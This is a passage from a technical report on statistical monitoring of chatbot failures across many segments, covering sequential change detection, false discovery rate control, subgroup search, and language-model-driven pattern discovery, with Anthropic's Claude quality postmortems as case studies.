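Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 steps. In some runs nothing changed, and in others the mean of each of 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. They compared e-d-BH with a method that applies BH to the CUSUM scores at each step, from *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012). Each method reported at its first alarm.

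| Method | FDR at the first report, no changes | FDR at the first report, 50 changes | Steps from the change to the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 29 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each step | 91% | 62% | 12 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 38 |

(The last column leaves out runs with a report before the change.)

At the usual 5% level, Gandy and Lau's method kept its guarantee. In quiet runs its FDR was 5.1% at step 100, 5.4% at step 200 and 4.7% at step 400, all consistent with 5% given the simulation error. But 91% of the quiet runs had a false alarm at some step, so reporting as soon as an alarm appeared raised the error rate from 5% to 91%. Dividing the level by 400 solved the problem but delayed the report by nine steps compared with e-d-BH.

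A Bayesian method did even worse in the quiet runs, with an FDR of 95% at the first report. It assumed that half the streams would eventually change, which was false in those runs. When the changes followed its assumptions, it took half as long as e-d-BH to report and had an FDR of 3.8%. Pooled estimates depend on the prior in the same way.

A first report contained only about two real changes on average, so Dandapanthula and Ramdas also measured how long it took to flag 80% of the changed streams. When 50 streams had changed, e-d-BH took 77 steps and a fixed threshold of 800,000 took 112. When only ten had changed, they took 85 and 104. As with ordinary BH, the advantage of e-d-BH grows with the number of failures. Separate charts that corrected for the 400 steps but not for the 100 streams took only 61 to 68 steps, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of runs in which nothing changed.

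These charts were all tuned to the exact size of the rise, which a real company wouldn't know. In another simulation with count data, many of the changed streams with low baseline counts were still undetected 100 steps after the change. That simulation is more like the grid, where small languages have very few failures.

If the company only needs to know that something has changed, it can find out sooner. In a simulation where 25 of 50 streams changed slightly, a chart of the summed CUSUM scores took 8 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 27 for e-d-BH at a similar ARL. When only five streams changed, the summed chart took 37 steps and e-d-BH took 44. The summed chart doesn't identify which streams changed, so it is better suited to detecting a bad release than a localized failure.

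### Guarantees for dates chosen in advance

Gandy and Lau designed their method for hospitals. A factory can stop a machine after an alarm and restart its chart at zero, but a hospital with poor results usually stays open. Their chart therefore keeps running and signals for as long as its score is high. They also cap the score so that it can fall quickly once the problem ends. In their example, a stream was abnormal from step 20 to step 60. The capped chart signalled from step 33 to step 66, and an uncapped one from step 33 to step 86. A chart that restarted after each alarm signalled four times and gave no sign that the problem had ended.

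A chatbot is more like the hospital, since the company will usually keep it running while engineers look for the fault. The method uses a loose definition of a false alarm, counting an alarm as false only if the stream has been normal since its score was last at zero. An alarm that lingers after a repair can therefore still count as correct. The method also requires the streams to be independent.

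Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, avoid the independence requirement. They divide each Shiryaev-Roberts score by the number of steps so far, which turns it into an e-value, and then apply e-BH. The company can add and remove streams as it launches or withdraws products. In their simulation, 100 streams were active at any time, and a new stream replaced each one that raised an alarm. With a 10% limit, the highest FDR at any step was 1.3%. Changed streams went undetected for a total of 466 steps, compared with 826 and 1,368 for two older methods. A boosted version that assumes positive dependence reduced the total to 238 steps, with a highest FDR of 8.1%.

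This method's threshold rises in proportion to time. With 100 streams and a 5% limit, the threshold is 2,000 times the step number, divided by the number of alarms. It is lower than e-d-BH's threshold until step 400, when the two are equal. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison, the method flagged 80% of 50 changed streams in 68 steps instead of 77. On the grid, the rising threshold would matter little, since the average wait for a tripled cell would grow from about seven weeks after one year to about eight weeks after ten years.

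Both methods suit a report with a fixed date, such as a monthly safety review. Their guarantees don't apply if a team reports as soon as it sees an alarm.

### Guarantees that hold at any time

A company can have an ordinary 5% FDR whenever it reports, but only if the ARL is infinite. Dandapanthula and Ramdas achieve this by replacing e-detectors with e-processes, which are scores with an expected value of at most 1 in an unchanged cell, whenever the company stops. If nothing ever changes, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

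In the betting picture, the company now has one dollar for each cell instead of a new dollar every week. It divides that dollar in advance among all the weeks in which a change might begin. One way is to give week j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), so week 1 gets half a dollar, week 2 gets a sixth, and week 520 gets less than a 250,000th. The bet on a late change therefore starts with a tiny stake and needs more evidence to raise an alarm. On the grid, an alarm for a tripled cell would take about six weeks if the change came at the beginning, but ten or eleven if it came after ten years.

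That is slower than e-d-BH, whose delay does not depend on when the change comes, but it is still practical because the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of time. The extra delay would be much longer in a cell with little traffic, where each week adds little evidence.

### Spending and regaining an error budget

Online FDR methods handle a sequence of tests with no fixed end. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced, the company starts with an error budget. Each test without an alarm reduces the budget, and each alarm adds to it. LORD sets the significance levels from a declining series and starts a new series after each alarm. SAFFRON reduces the budget only for tests with large p-values. Like Storey's version of BH, it therefore gains most when many null hypotheses are false.

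LORD and SAFFRON limit the FDR over all alarms the company has raised so far, under assumptions about how the p-values depend on one another. If nothing has ever changed, this also limits the chance of ever raising an alarm, as with e-processes.

The budget for each test shrinks during a long period without alarms. Suppose the company tests the 20,000 cells one after another each week and divides 5% among the tests with the same 1/(j(j + 1)) weights as above. After a year without alarms, a cell would need 21 failures to raise one. Practical versions use series that decline more slowly, but the terms of any series with a finite total must approach zero. The number of failures needed also depends on the order of the tests. From the second alarm onwards, each alarm starts a new series that divides another 5%, so the next cell tested could raise an alarm with only six failures, although there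 is no good reason to be so lenient with that cell.

Online FDR also counts old and new alarms together, so real alarms from years ago allow more false ones today. Each test also needs a finished p-value. Bartroff and Song point this out when they distinguish this setting from their own, in which many streams are still collecting data. Online FDR therefore fits a sequence of separate investigations, such as a test of each new release, better than weekly checks of the same cells.

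The next table sets out what each approach offers a team that never stops monitoring, with a 5% limit where one applies.

| Approach | Guarantee | If nothing ever changes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate chart for each cell | A minimum average time to each cell's first false alarm | False alarms keep arriving at a steady rate |
| Gandy and Lau | FDR of 5% on any date chosen in advance | Alarms on up to 5% of such dates |
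| Lee and colleagues | The same, with dependent and changing cells | A rising threshold makes false alarms rarer |
| e-d-BH | FDR that grows at most in proportion to the expected wait | A minimum average time to the first false alarm anywhere |
| E-processes | FDR of 5% whenever the team reports | At least a 95% chance of no false alarm ever |
| LORD and SAFFRON | FDR of 5% over all alarms so far | The same, but the tests become ever stricter |

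A limit on the rate of false alarms seems most useful for weekly monitoring of the grid. A team that expects to work for decades doesn't need a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, and can plan staffing around five a week or one a year. E-processes make more sense where a single alarm has drastic consequences, such as automatically withdrawing the chatbot from a country.

### Ten slices of a failing classifier

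Shihab and Habib tested repeated monitoring on an actual model in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, a preprint from August 2026. They trained a small image classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object and treated each kind as a slice with its own error rate. The classifier then processed a stream of 20,000 images. From image 10,000 onwards, they added more and more noise to the images, and the classifier's average error rate rose from 39% to 78%. They repeated the experiment 200 times.

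One monitor used an ordinary 95% confidence interval for each slice and raised an alarm the first time any slice's interval excluded its baseline. Such an interval is valid for one slice checked once. In all 200 runs, this monitor raised a false alarm before the noise began, typically after about 320 images, or about 32 of each kind.

The other monitor used wider intervals that hold for all slices at all times. It divided the 5% among the slices and successive periods, each four times as long as the one before. It raised no false alarms before the noise began and detected the problem in all 200 runs. But the median delay was 7,156 images, by which time the noise had reached about 70% of its final strength. The cat slice triggered the alarm first in 162 runs.

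Protecting against repeated looks does not by itself widen the intervals much. Shihab and Habib prove that the squared width of such intervals must grow with the logarithm of the number of slices, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the monitoring time. In their calculations for a single slice, extending the monitoring from 100 steps to 100,000 increased the smallest possible squared width by 30%. Increasing the number of slices from one to 256, with monitoring held at 100 steps, more than doubled it.

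Other choices in the experiment probably explain much of the delay. The noise increased gradually, so there was little to detect at first. The intervals also use the average of all the data since the start, so 10,000 healthy images dilute the later errors. A CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero, but the experiment did not include one. Narrower intervals were also available. In a separate simulation, a plain Bonferroni correction over every slice and step gave intervals a little over half as wide, although it requires a fixed end date.

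The method also relies on the normal distribution. In simulations with 100 slices and an error rate of 10%, all its intervals held in only 88% of runs instead of the intended 95%, until Shihab and Habib grouped the data into batches. Failures on the grid are a thousand times rarer, so a company would do better with charts that use the Poisson distribution.

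## Searching for failing segments that nobody listed in advance

All the tests so far cover cells that the company defined before it looked at the data. But a fault may affect a group not on the grid, such as new users who talk to the chatbot at night. The company has to search for such a group, and a search through enough groups will turn up some that look bad by chance.

Suppose the company records 20 yes-or-no attributes for each conversation, such as whether the account is new and whether the user spoke or typed. An analyst reviews a week's 1,000 cases of dangerous medical advice and notices that 92 share one combination of four attributes. If each attribute independently splits the traffic in half, this segment should have had 1,000/16 = 62.5 cases. The p-value is 0.0003, and the analyst has run only one test.

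That p-value would be correct if the analyst had chosen the segment before seeing the data. But the analyst would have picked a different segment if it had stood out more, so in effect they compared all the segments by eye and tested only the one that looked worst. With 20 attributes, there are 87,440 segments that combine up to four of them. If nothing has changed, an average of up to 25 of these segments will have a p-value this low each week.

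The number of hidden tests grows quickly as segments combine more attributes. If a segment fixes all 20 attributes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible segments. If it can also leave some attributes open, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Ten million conversations spread over the million segments that fix every attribute average about ten per segment. In 38% of ordinary weeks, at least two of the 1,000 medical advice failures will fall in the same segment by chance. That segment will appear to have a failure rate of about one in five, 2,000 times the baseline.

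### Confirming a segment on fresh data

The simplest valid approach is to search one set of data and test the result on another. For example, an analyst can search the first week's data for suspicious segments by any method, including reading conversations and guessing. The second week's data played no part in the choice, so an ordinary test on them is valid. If the analyst picks 20 candidate segments, the company only has to correct for 20 tests.

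The next table compares this approach with a Bonferroni correction over all 87,440 segments. It assumes that the failure rate has risen by half in one four-attribute segment and that the company accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

| How the company tests | Failures needed in the segment | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One segment named in advance, one week | 77 (62.5 expected) | 97% |
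| All 87,440 segments, one week | 106 (62.5 expected) | 11% |
| All 87,440 segments, two weeks combined | 184 (125 expected) | 61% |
| Search in week one, test the worst 20 in week two | about 93, then 87 | about 40% |

Not knowing which segment is failing reduces the chance of detecting it in one week from 97% to 11%. With two weeks of data, testing every segment on all the data and correcting for the number of tests works better than searching one part of the data and testing on the other, because both weeks count as evidence. But the correction requires a complete list of the segments that the search could have chosen. An analyst who reads conversations and forms hunches has no such list, so those hunches need to be tested on fresh data.

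A fault that lasts only a few days may be gone by the second week. The company can instead split a single week's data at random, search one half for failing segments, and test them on the other. It should split the data by user, not by conversation, because one person's repeated requests could otherwise create a pattern in the first half and confirm it in the second.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

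An auditor can also calculate confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. If all the bounds are correct at once in 95% of data sets, the bound for whichever group the auditor picks afterwards is correct in at least 95% of them, because it is one of those bounds. The auditor can search the data freely and report any of these groups without further correction.

Cherian and Candès applied this idea to fairness audits in 2024 using the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the audit data to estimate how far the results could vary by chance. To cover all groups, the auditor can record the largest error in any group in each sample and base the margin on those maximums. Overlapping groups tend to have similar errors, so this margin can be narrower than Bonferroni's, but it still has to be wider than the margin for a single group named in advance.

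Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. They define a group's disparity as its average score on a measure such as error rate, minus a target such as the population average. Auditors can use the method for certification, which tests whether the disparities could all be zero, or for flagging, which looks for particular groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance.

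To test a proposed disparity, the method gives every observation a weight, starting with equal weights that sum to 1. It then changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted data have exactly the proposed disparity. If the weights have to change a lot, the data are hard to reconcile with that disparity. With pᵢ as the weight of observation i among n observations, the test statistic is

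−2 × the sum of log(n × pᵢ).

In large samples, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution if the proposed disparity is correct. The auditor can therefore get a p-value without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. To flag groups, the auditor calculates a p-value for each one and applies BH.

In simulations with a target of 95%, the new method's confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of runs, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With 4,000 observations in ten groups, the bootstrap simulation took 50 minutes and the new method took 28. A simplified version took about two seconds.

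The method's guarantee for flagging groups is narrower than its general aims suggest. Tang and colleagues prove FDR control for BH only in large samples and only for groups that do not overlap. They also assume a fixed, finite list of groups, each with a substantial share of the population. Segments that share attributes overlap, and a million segments with ten conversations each are much too small. The FDR simulation had only two groups, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a search through thousands.

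They also tried the method on COMPAS, a tool used in US courts that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 5 or more as predictions of reoffending. Those predictions were right more often for African-American defendants than for white ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

BH flagged African-American men under 25 as above the figure for white defendants, with a tolerance of one percentage point. In a second test against the overall average, it flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 as below it. The abstract names white women as the low group and describes the measure as the rate of positive predictions, a different quantity. The groups also appear to overlap, since some combine sex with age and others race with age. The audit illustrates the method, but the method's proof does not cover this list of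 groups.

### Corrections inside a subgroup search

Some tools search for failing subgroups automatically. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, tests subgroups as its search reaches them and corrects with alpha-investing, the method that uses up and regains an error budget. The number of tests therefore doesn't have to be known in advance. But alpha-investing requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier results were. That validity is doubtful when the search moves from a suspicious group to a smaller group inside it and tests both on the same data.

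*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) separates the search from the test. It looks for groups, such as women in rural areas, in which a classifier is unusually bad at ranking people. It measures ranking by the ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A group's basic score is the AUC for the whole data set minus the AUC for the group.

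The search starts with broad groups and adds conditions to narrow them. At each step, it calculates the highest score any narrower group could reach, and skips all of those groups if that score is too low to make the list. On US census data, this shortened one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. Skipping groups does not reduce the number of hidden tests, because a skipped group could have made the list if its data had been different.

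To account for those tests, SubROC tests the groups it has found on a separate part of the data. For each group, it draws 1,000 random sets of people with the same size and balance of positive and negative cases. The p-value is the share of these sets that score at least as badly as the group. Because the groups may overlap in any way, SubROC then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY).

Siegl and colleagues compared the full tool with a basic search that ranked groups by AUC alone. On the census data, the basic search's five worst groups averaged 25 people, and only one passed the test on separate data. The full tool also favors larger and more balanced groups. Its top five averaged 6,753 people, and 99 of its top 100 passed. On a small data set of 690 credit applications, the full tool found 41 groups by AUC, and none passed.

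Using only 1,000 random sets weakens the guarantee. For 100 groups, BY requires a p-value of about 0.0001 for a single alarm, but the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. A lone group can therefore raise an alarm only if none of the 1,000 sets scores as badly, which gives it a p-value of zero. An unchanged group has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. If all 100 groups are unchanged and the tests are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 10%, not the intended 5%. Drawing 100,000 sets would solve the problem.

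The full tool can find a small failing group despite its preference for larger ones. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a classifier's ranking for a group of 54 people, about 0.4% of the data they searched. The full tool put this group at the top of its list with every size preference they tried, while the basic search missed it. However, even the full tool missed the group when they replaced the AUC with either of two other measures of ranking quality. They planted only one group, so the experiment doesn't show how often the tool misses small failures.

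### Language models that propose their own patterns

A search over fixed attributes can find only segments that those attributes can describe. A language model can propose any pattern it can put into words, so the number of possible hypotheses has no clear limit. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested e-BH on such searches. It cut the FDR from 40% or more to about 10% but lost 36% of the true discoveries. The team also designed a search that finds more true patterns under the same FDR limit.

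The researchers distinguish a single example, such as one harmful answer, from a pattern, which is a claim about how often a certain kind of request produces a certain kind of answer. They set five tasks, two with text and three with images. In one, a language model looked for dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for kinds of prompts that make an image model draw cats of a particular colour.

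They first tried five existing methods without any statistical check. The simplest asked the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive, an investigator agent, sent several rounds of queries and logged the answers. Asking the model about itself did worst on the text tasks, where 93% of the reported patterns were false. The results also varied greatly between tasks. In the recipe task with a Claude model as the searcher, a method that looked for difficult cases had an FDR of only 8%.

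Even with e-BH, the FDR exceeded the 10% target on some image tasks, reaching 29% in one case. The researchers suggest that some hypotheses were not worded clearly enough to test reliably.

### How DISCO adapts to the number of patterns

Part of the lost power comes from having to give e-BH the number of patterns tested, K, in advance. A lone pattern needs an e-value of at least K/α, where α is the FDR limit. A searcher with 900 queries in batches of 30 could test up to 30 patterns, so K has to be 30, and with a 10% limit a lone pattern needs an e-value of 300. If the searcher tests only 12 patterns, setting K to 12 would have lowered the required e-value to 120.

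The researchers convert each batch's p-value p into an e-value with the formula κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. The e-values from three such batches multiply to 125, which is enough for a pattern to count as a discovery when K is 12 but not when K is 30.

The searcher can't set K by counting the patterns at the end, because the count may depend on chance results. If a false pattern does well in its first batch by chance, the searcher may spend more queries on it and test fewer other patterns. K would then be lowest in the runs where a false pattern has a high e-value, and the proof of e-BH does not cover this case.

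The researchers' own method, DISCO, avoids the problem by restricting the search:

1. The language model chooses a pattern, either a new one or one that it has tested before.
2. A separate call to a language model writes a fresh batch of queries for that pattern, and DISCO multiplies the resulting e-value into the pattern's running total.
3. The model that chooses the next pattern learns only whether each total is weak, moderate or strong. It never receives the exact total or the target's answers.
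4. DISCO stops testing a pattern once its total reaches 50 or after three batches. It also drops patterns with weak totals.
5. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of patterns actually tested, after a small adjustment to the limit.

Because the choices depend only on these rough categories, the exact total of a false pattern reveals nothing more about K once its category is known. The researchers can therefore bound the error. In the simplest version,

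FDR ≤ α × A + Kₘₐₓ × H,

where A is the average total of a false pattern that never reaches the stopping value, H is the chance that a false pattern does reach it, and Kₘₐₓ is the largest possible number of patterns. With α at 5%, κ at 0.5, a stopping value of 200 and at most 30 patterns, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. Other settings give much weaker bounds, including one of 28%.

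Dropping weak patterns also leaves more queries for the promising ones. With κ at 0.5, about three quarters of false patterns would drop out after one batch. The table compares DISCO with an otherwise similar search that fixes K in advance, and with three other approaches.

| Method | True patterns per run, text | True patterns per run, images | Estimated FDR, text | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
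| Investigator agent, no check | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Batch search with K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | under 1% | 1% |
| Batch search, every e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the search with K fixed in advance. It had no real advantage when an image model had to complete symmetrical drawings. On that task, both searches found about one true pattern per run, and the investigator agent without a check found about two.

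The last row shows the results of reporting every pattern whose e-value reaches 10, with no correction for the number of patterns. This rule did about as well as DISCO, probably because most of the patterns the language models pursued were real. In a separate simulation with few real patterns, the uncorrected rule exceeded its FDR limit and DISCO did not. A company looking for rare failures is in a situation closer to that simulation, so it should not rely on the uncorrected rule.

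### How the study decided which patterns were true

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so Madras and colleagues used replication to estimate which discoveries were true. For each reported pattern, they generated about 100 new queries, ran a new test, and counted the pattern as true if the p-value was 0.05 or less. In one pattern that passed, an image model drew more orange cats when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one. The investigator agent's claim that a model correctly completes fewer than 90% of half-drawn Chinese characters failed, because the model completed 95 out of 100 in the new test.

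A true but weak pattern can easily fail such a test, so for their main FDR estimate the researchers applied Storey's idea to the new p-values. They doubled the number of p-values above 0.5 and divided by the number of reported patterns. The two estimates mostly agreed on average but sometimes differed for individual tasks.

The replication is not fully independent, because both stages used the same searcher model and target model. If the searcher makes the same error about a kind of request in both stages, that error can look like a confirmed pattern. The researchers acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts worded differently and leave that question to future work.

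The version of the method used in the language model experiments keeps the FDR below 10% only if no false pattern reaches the stopping value of 50. The researchers put the chance that one does at about 3% per run on average, so the FDR over all runs could be as high as about 13%. The proof also assumes that the target model stays the same and that each answer depends only on its own query. It does not cover a searcher that reuses old answers or rewrites a hypothesis after seeing the answers. A low FDR also doesn't mean that the list is complete or that its patterns matter.

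The company's main difficulty is that its failures are so rare. The behaviours in the study were common enough to measure with batches of 20 to 50 queries. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a budget of 900 ordinary medical questions would produce 0.09 failures on average, too few to test anything. The company could use deliberately difficult prompts to find out which kinds of request trigger a fault. It would still have to add the suspected segment to the grid and test it on the next week's traffic to learn whether the fault has become more common among its users.

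## Missing a real failure in a small segment, and what each error costs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its chatbot, Claude, give worse answers in August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

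Some users were affected much more than these percentages indicate. A user who reached a wrong server often stayed there, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

In late August, a configuration mistake occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Around the same time, new code exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for a chip), and the model sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

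Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

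### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes that each affected a different part of the traffic.

| Change | In effect | Affected users | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Those who kept the default setting | Slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
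| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour | Nothing, because the bug needed a resumed session |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Those using any of three models | No drop before release, then a 3% drop on one of a broader set of evaluations |

Together, the problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms users saw depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. As in 2025, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

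### Which faults a finer breakdown could have caught

A finer breakdown might have caught the routing error sooner, but only if it separated requests by server type. Misrouted requests could come from any language or type of customer, so the grid in our example could have spread the fault thinly over thousands of cells. For detecting the stray characters, a suitable measure mattered more than a finer grid. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so even a few cases are strong evidence of a fault. Anthropic has since added a test for stray characters.

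To catch the bug in resumed sessions, Anthropic would have had to separate sessions by how long they had been idle and measure something that the bug changed, such as how often Claude repeated itself. Users' own logs probably contained the data for such measures. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, cited by InfoQ, found that Claude had started to edit code sooner and research it less. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms fit the three changes.

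Evaluations that never resumed an old session could not have detected that bug at any threshold, because it did not affect their results. A looser threshold would have produced more false alarms without helping to find the bug. The same applies to the instruction to write less if Anthropic ran only evaluations whose scores the instruction did not lower. Xie argues for designing measurement and monitoring together, since a test can detect changes only in the quantity being measured. The change to the default reasoning was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic saw the loss of quality but misjudged how much users would mind.

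### How much data a correction costs

When the measure does register the fault, the company can work out how much extra data it needs to correct for multiple tests. In a cell with many failures, the count roughly follows a normal distribution. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the baseline at which the test raises an alarm. For 80% power, the new average has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the amount of data. The data needed is therefore proportional to

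(z + 0.84)².

| Rule for 20,000 cells | p-value needed | z | Data needed, compared with one uncorrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Five false alarms a week | 0.00025 | 3.48 | 3.0 times |
| BH with ten alarms | 0.000025 | 4.06 | 3.9 times |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000025 | 4.56 | 4.7 times |

Detecting a 10% rise, for example, requires about 620 expected failures in a segment without a correction and about 2,900 with Bonferroni. The medical advice category, with 1,000 expected failures a week, would reach the first number in less than one week and the second in about three weeks.

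Lazzeroni and Ray (2012) derive the same formula for genetics in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*. Their multiples are a little lower, at 3.7 for 10,000 tests and 4.2 for 50,000, because they test for changes in both directions and so start from a stricter single test. The amount of data needed rises fastest over the first few tests. Going from one test to ten requires 70% more data, but going from one million to ten million requires only 13% more.

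On the grid, doubling the number of cells to 40,000 raises the data needed per cell by about 5%. But if the company doubles the number by splitting its traffic, each cell also has half as much data, which matters far more than the stricter threshold.

The BH figure is harder to plan with because it depends on how many alarms there will be. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this point about product experiments at Spotify. Companies rarely do the calculation for BH, which requires assumptions about how many effects are real.

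Correcting for multiple tests usually reduces statistical power much less than diluting a fault in a global average does. Suppose users mark 5% of answers as bad, but 6% when a request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share rises to only 5.008%, and a single test on all traffic needs about 46 million rated answers to detect the change. A test on the affected servers alone needs about 3,000, which the company would collect in about 370,000 rated answers overall. Testing the right segment therefore needs 125 times less traffic, and a Bonferroni correction over 20,000 segments increases the number of answers needed by a factor of only 4.7.

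If a fault affects a share f of the traffic, testing the affected segment separately reduces the traffic needed by a factor of 1/f. Even with a Bonferroni correction, the separate test is better when f is below about a fifth. The routing error affected a smaller share than that even at its worst hour.

### Cells with few conversations

These ratios apply only to cells with plenty of data. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* reports that Bonferroni may reduce power only a little in samples of tens of thousands of people but becomes too strict as the sample shrinks. The Icelandic cell is much smaller, with 5,000 conversations and 0.5 expected failures a week.

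| Rule | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a tripled rate in one week | Chance of detecting a tenfold rate | Rise detected in 80% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 failures | 19% | 88% | 9-fold |
| BH with ten alarms | 6 failures | 0.4% | 38% | 16-fold |
| Bonferroni | 7 failures | 0.1% | 24% | 18-fold |

Even without a correction, the company would miss a tripled rate in four weeks out of five. A looser threshold would help detect a tenfold rise, but no reasonable threshold makes one week of Icelandic data enough to detect a tripling. Chi (2007), in *Sample size and positive false discovery rate control for multiple testing*, studies this limit in general. With too little data per test, a company may be unable to keep the share of its alarms that are false at its target in the weeks when it has alarms.

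Simple alert rules have the opposite problem. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, warns that alerts can become oversensitive when traffic is low. FAUN.dev's *Error Budget Is All You Need* describes two remedies from the guide: generating artificial traffic or combining several small services.

For a chatbot, artificial traffic means test prompts. If the company sends 100 difficult medical questions in Icelandic every week and the model normally fails 5% of them, it can expect five failures instead of 0.5. But these prompts, like Anthropic's evaluations, would miss a fault that appears only in resumed sessions.

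### Longer windows and merged cells

The company can also collect more real data by waiting or by merging similar cells. Combining four weeks of Icelandic data, or one week of data from the Icelandic cells of four customer segments, raises the expected number of failures to two and the Bonferroni threshold from seven failures to twelve. The next table gives the chance of at least one alarm after a tenfold rise.

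| What the company tests | One cell fails for one week | One cell fails for four weeks | Four cells fail for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell, every week | 24% | 66% | 66% |
| Each cell, over four weeks | 3% | 98% | 13% |
| Four cells together, every week | 3% | 13% | 98% |

A longer window helps detect a failure that lasts, and merging cells helps detect one that affects all of them. Both make it much harder to detect a failure confined to one cell and one week. A long window also delays the result. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a tripled rate in the Icelandic cell with 85% power takes about half a year of data. With the cumulative charts described earlier, you don't have to choose one window in advance, but the evidence doesn't arrive faster.

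Merging cells makes more sense when faults spread across them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer evidence on both sides. They tested 61 combinations of model and settings with 3,150 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, covering ten languages and 18 categories of harm. Models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others too, which suggests that a shared mechanism produces most refusals. If so, a general weakening of that mechanism should show up in many categories, and the company would lose little by merging them.

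Languages were less predictable. 22 of the 61 combinations failed more often in English, although people often expect models to be least safe in languages with little training data. The prompts that were unexpectedly difficult in one language were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. A company that merged all its small languages could therefore hide a gap in one of them.

The evidence for a shared mechanism was also much weaker on a second set of prompts. More importantly, the study compares different models, while a monitoring company needs to know how faults spread when a single model changes. Merging categories within one language seems safer, as long as the company keeps testing the separate cells for large rises.

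### When an alarm is worth investigating

Power alone cannot tell the company where to put its threshold, because the answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a cell's failure rate has really risen, M the cost of missing a real failure, and C the cost of investigating a false alarm. If the company ignores the cell, its expected loss is p × M. If it investigates, it can expect to waste (1 − p) × C. It should therefore investigate when

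p × M > (1 − p) × C, or M/C > (1 − p)/p.

A real failure also takes time to investigate, so M is what the company loses from a miss on top of that time. At a probability of 1%, a miss has to cost 99 times as much as a check for the check to be worthwhile. The three failures in the Icelandic cell gave a probability of about 1.1%, which lowers the ratio to 90.

The same rule can set a threshold for the whole grid. Suppose the failure rate has tripled in 20 of the 20,000 cells. Each time the company lowers the threshold, it finds a few more of these cells and raises more false alarms.

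| Threshold lowered | Extra false alarms a week | Extra real rises found | Extra false alarms per real rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 failures to 9 | 4 | 1.4 | 3 |
| From 9 to 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 8 |
| From 8 to 7 | 69 | 2.8 | 25 |
| From 7 to 6 | 240 | 3.2 | 75 |
| From 6 to 5 | 721 | 3.2 | 225 |

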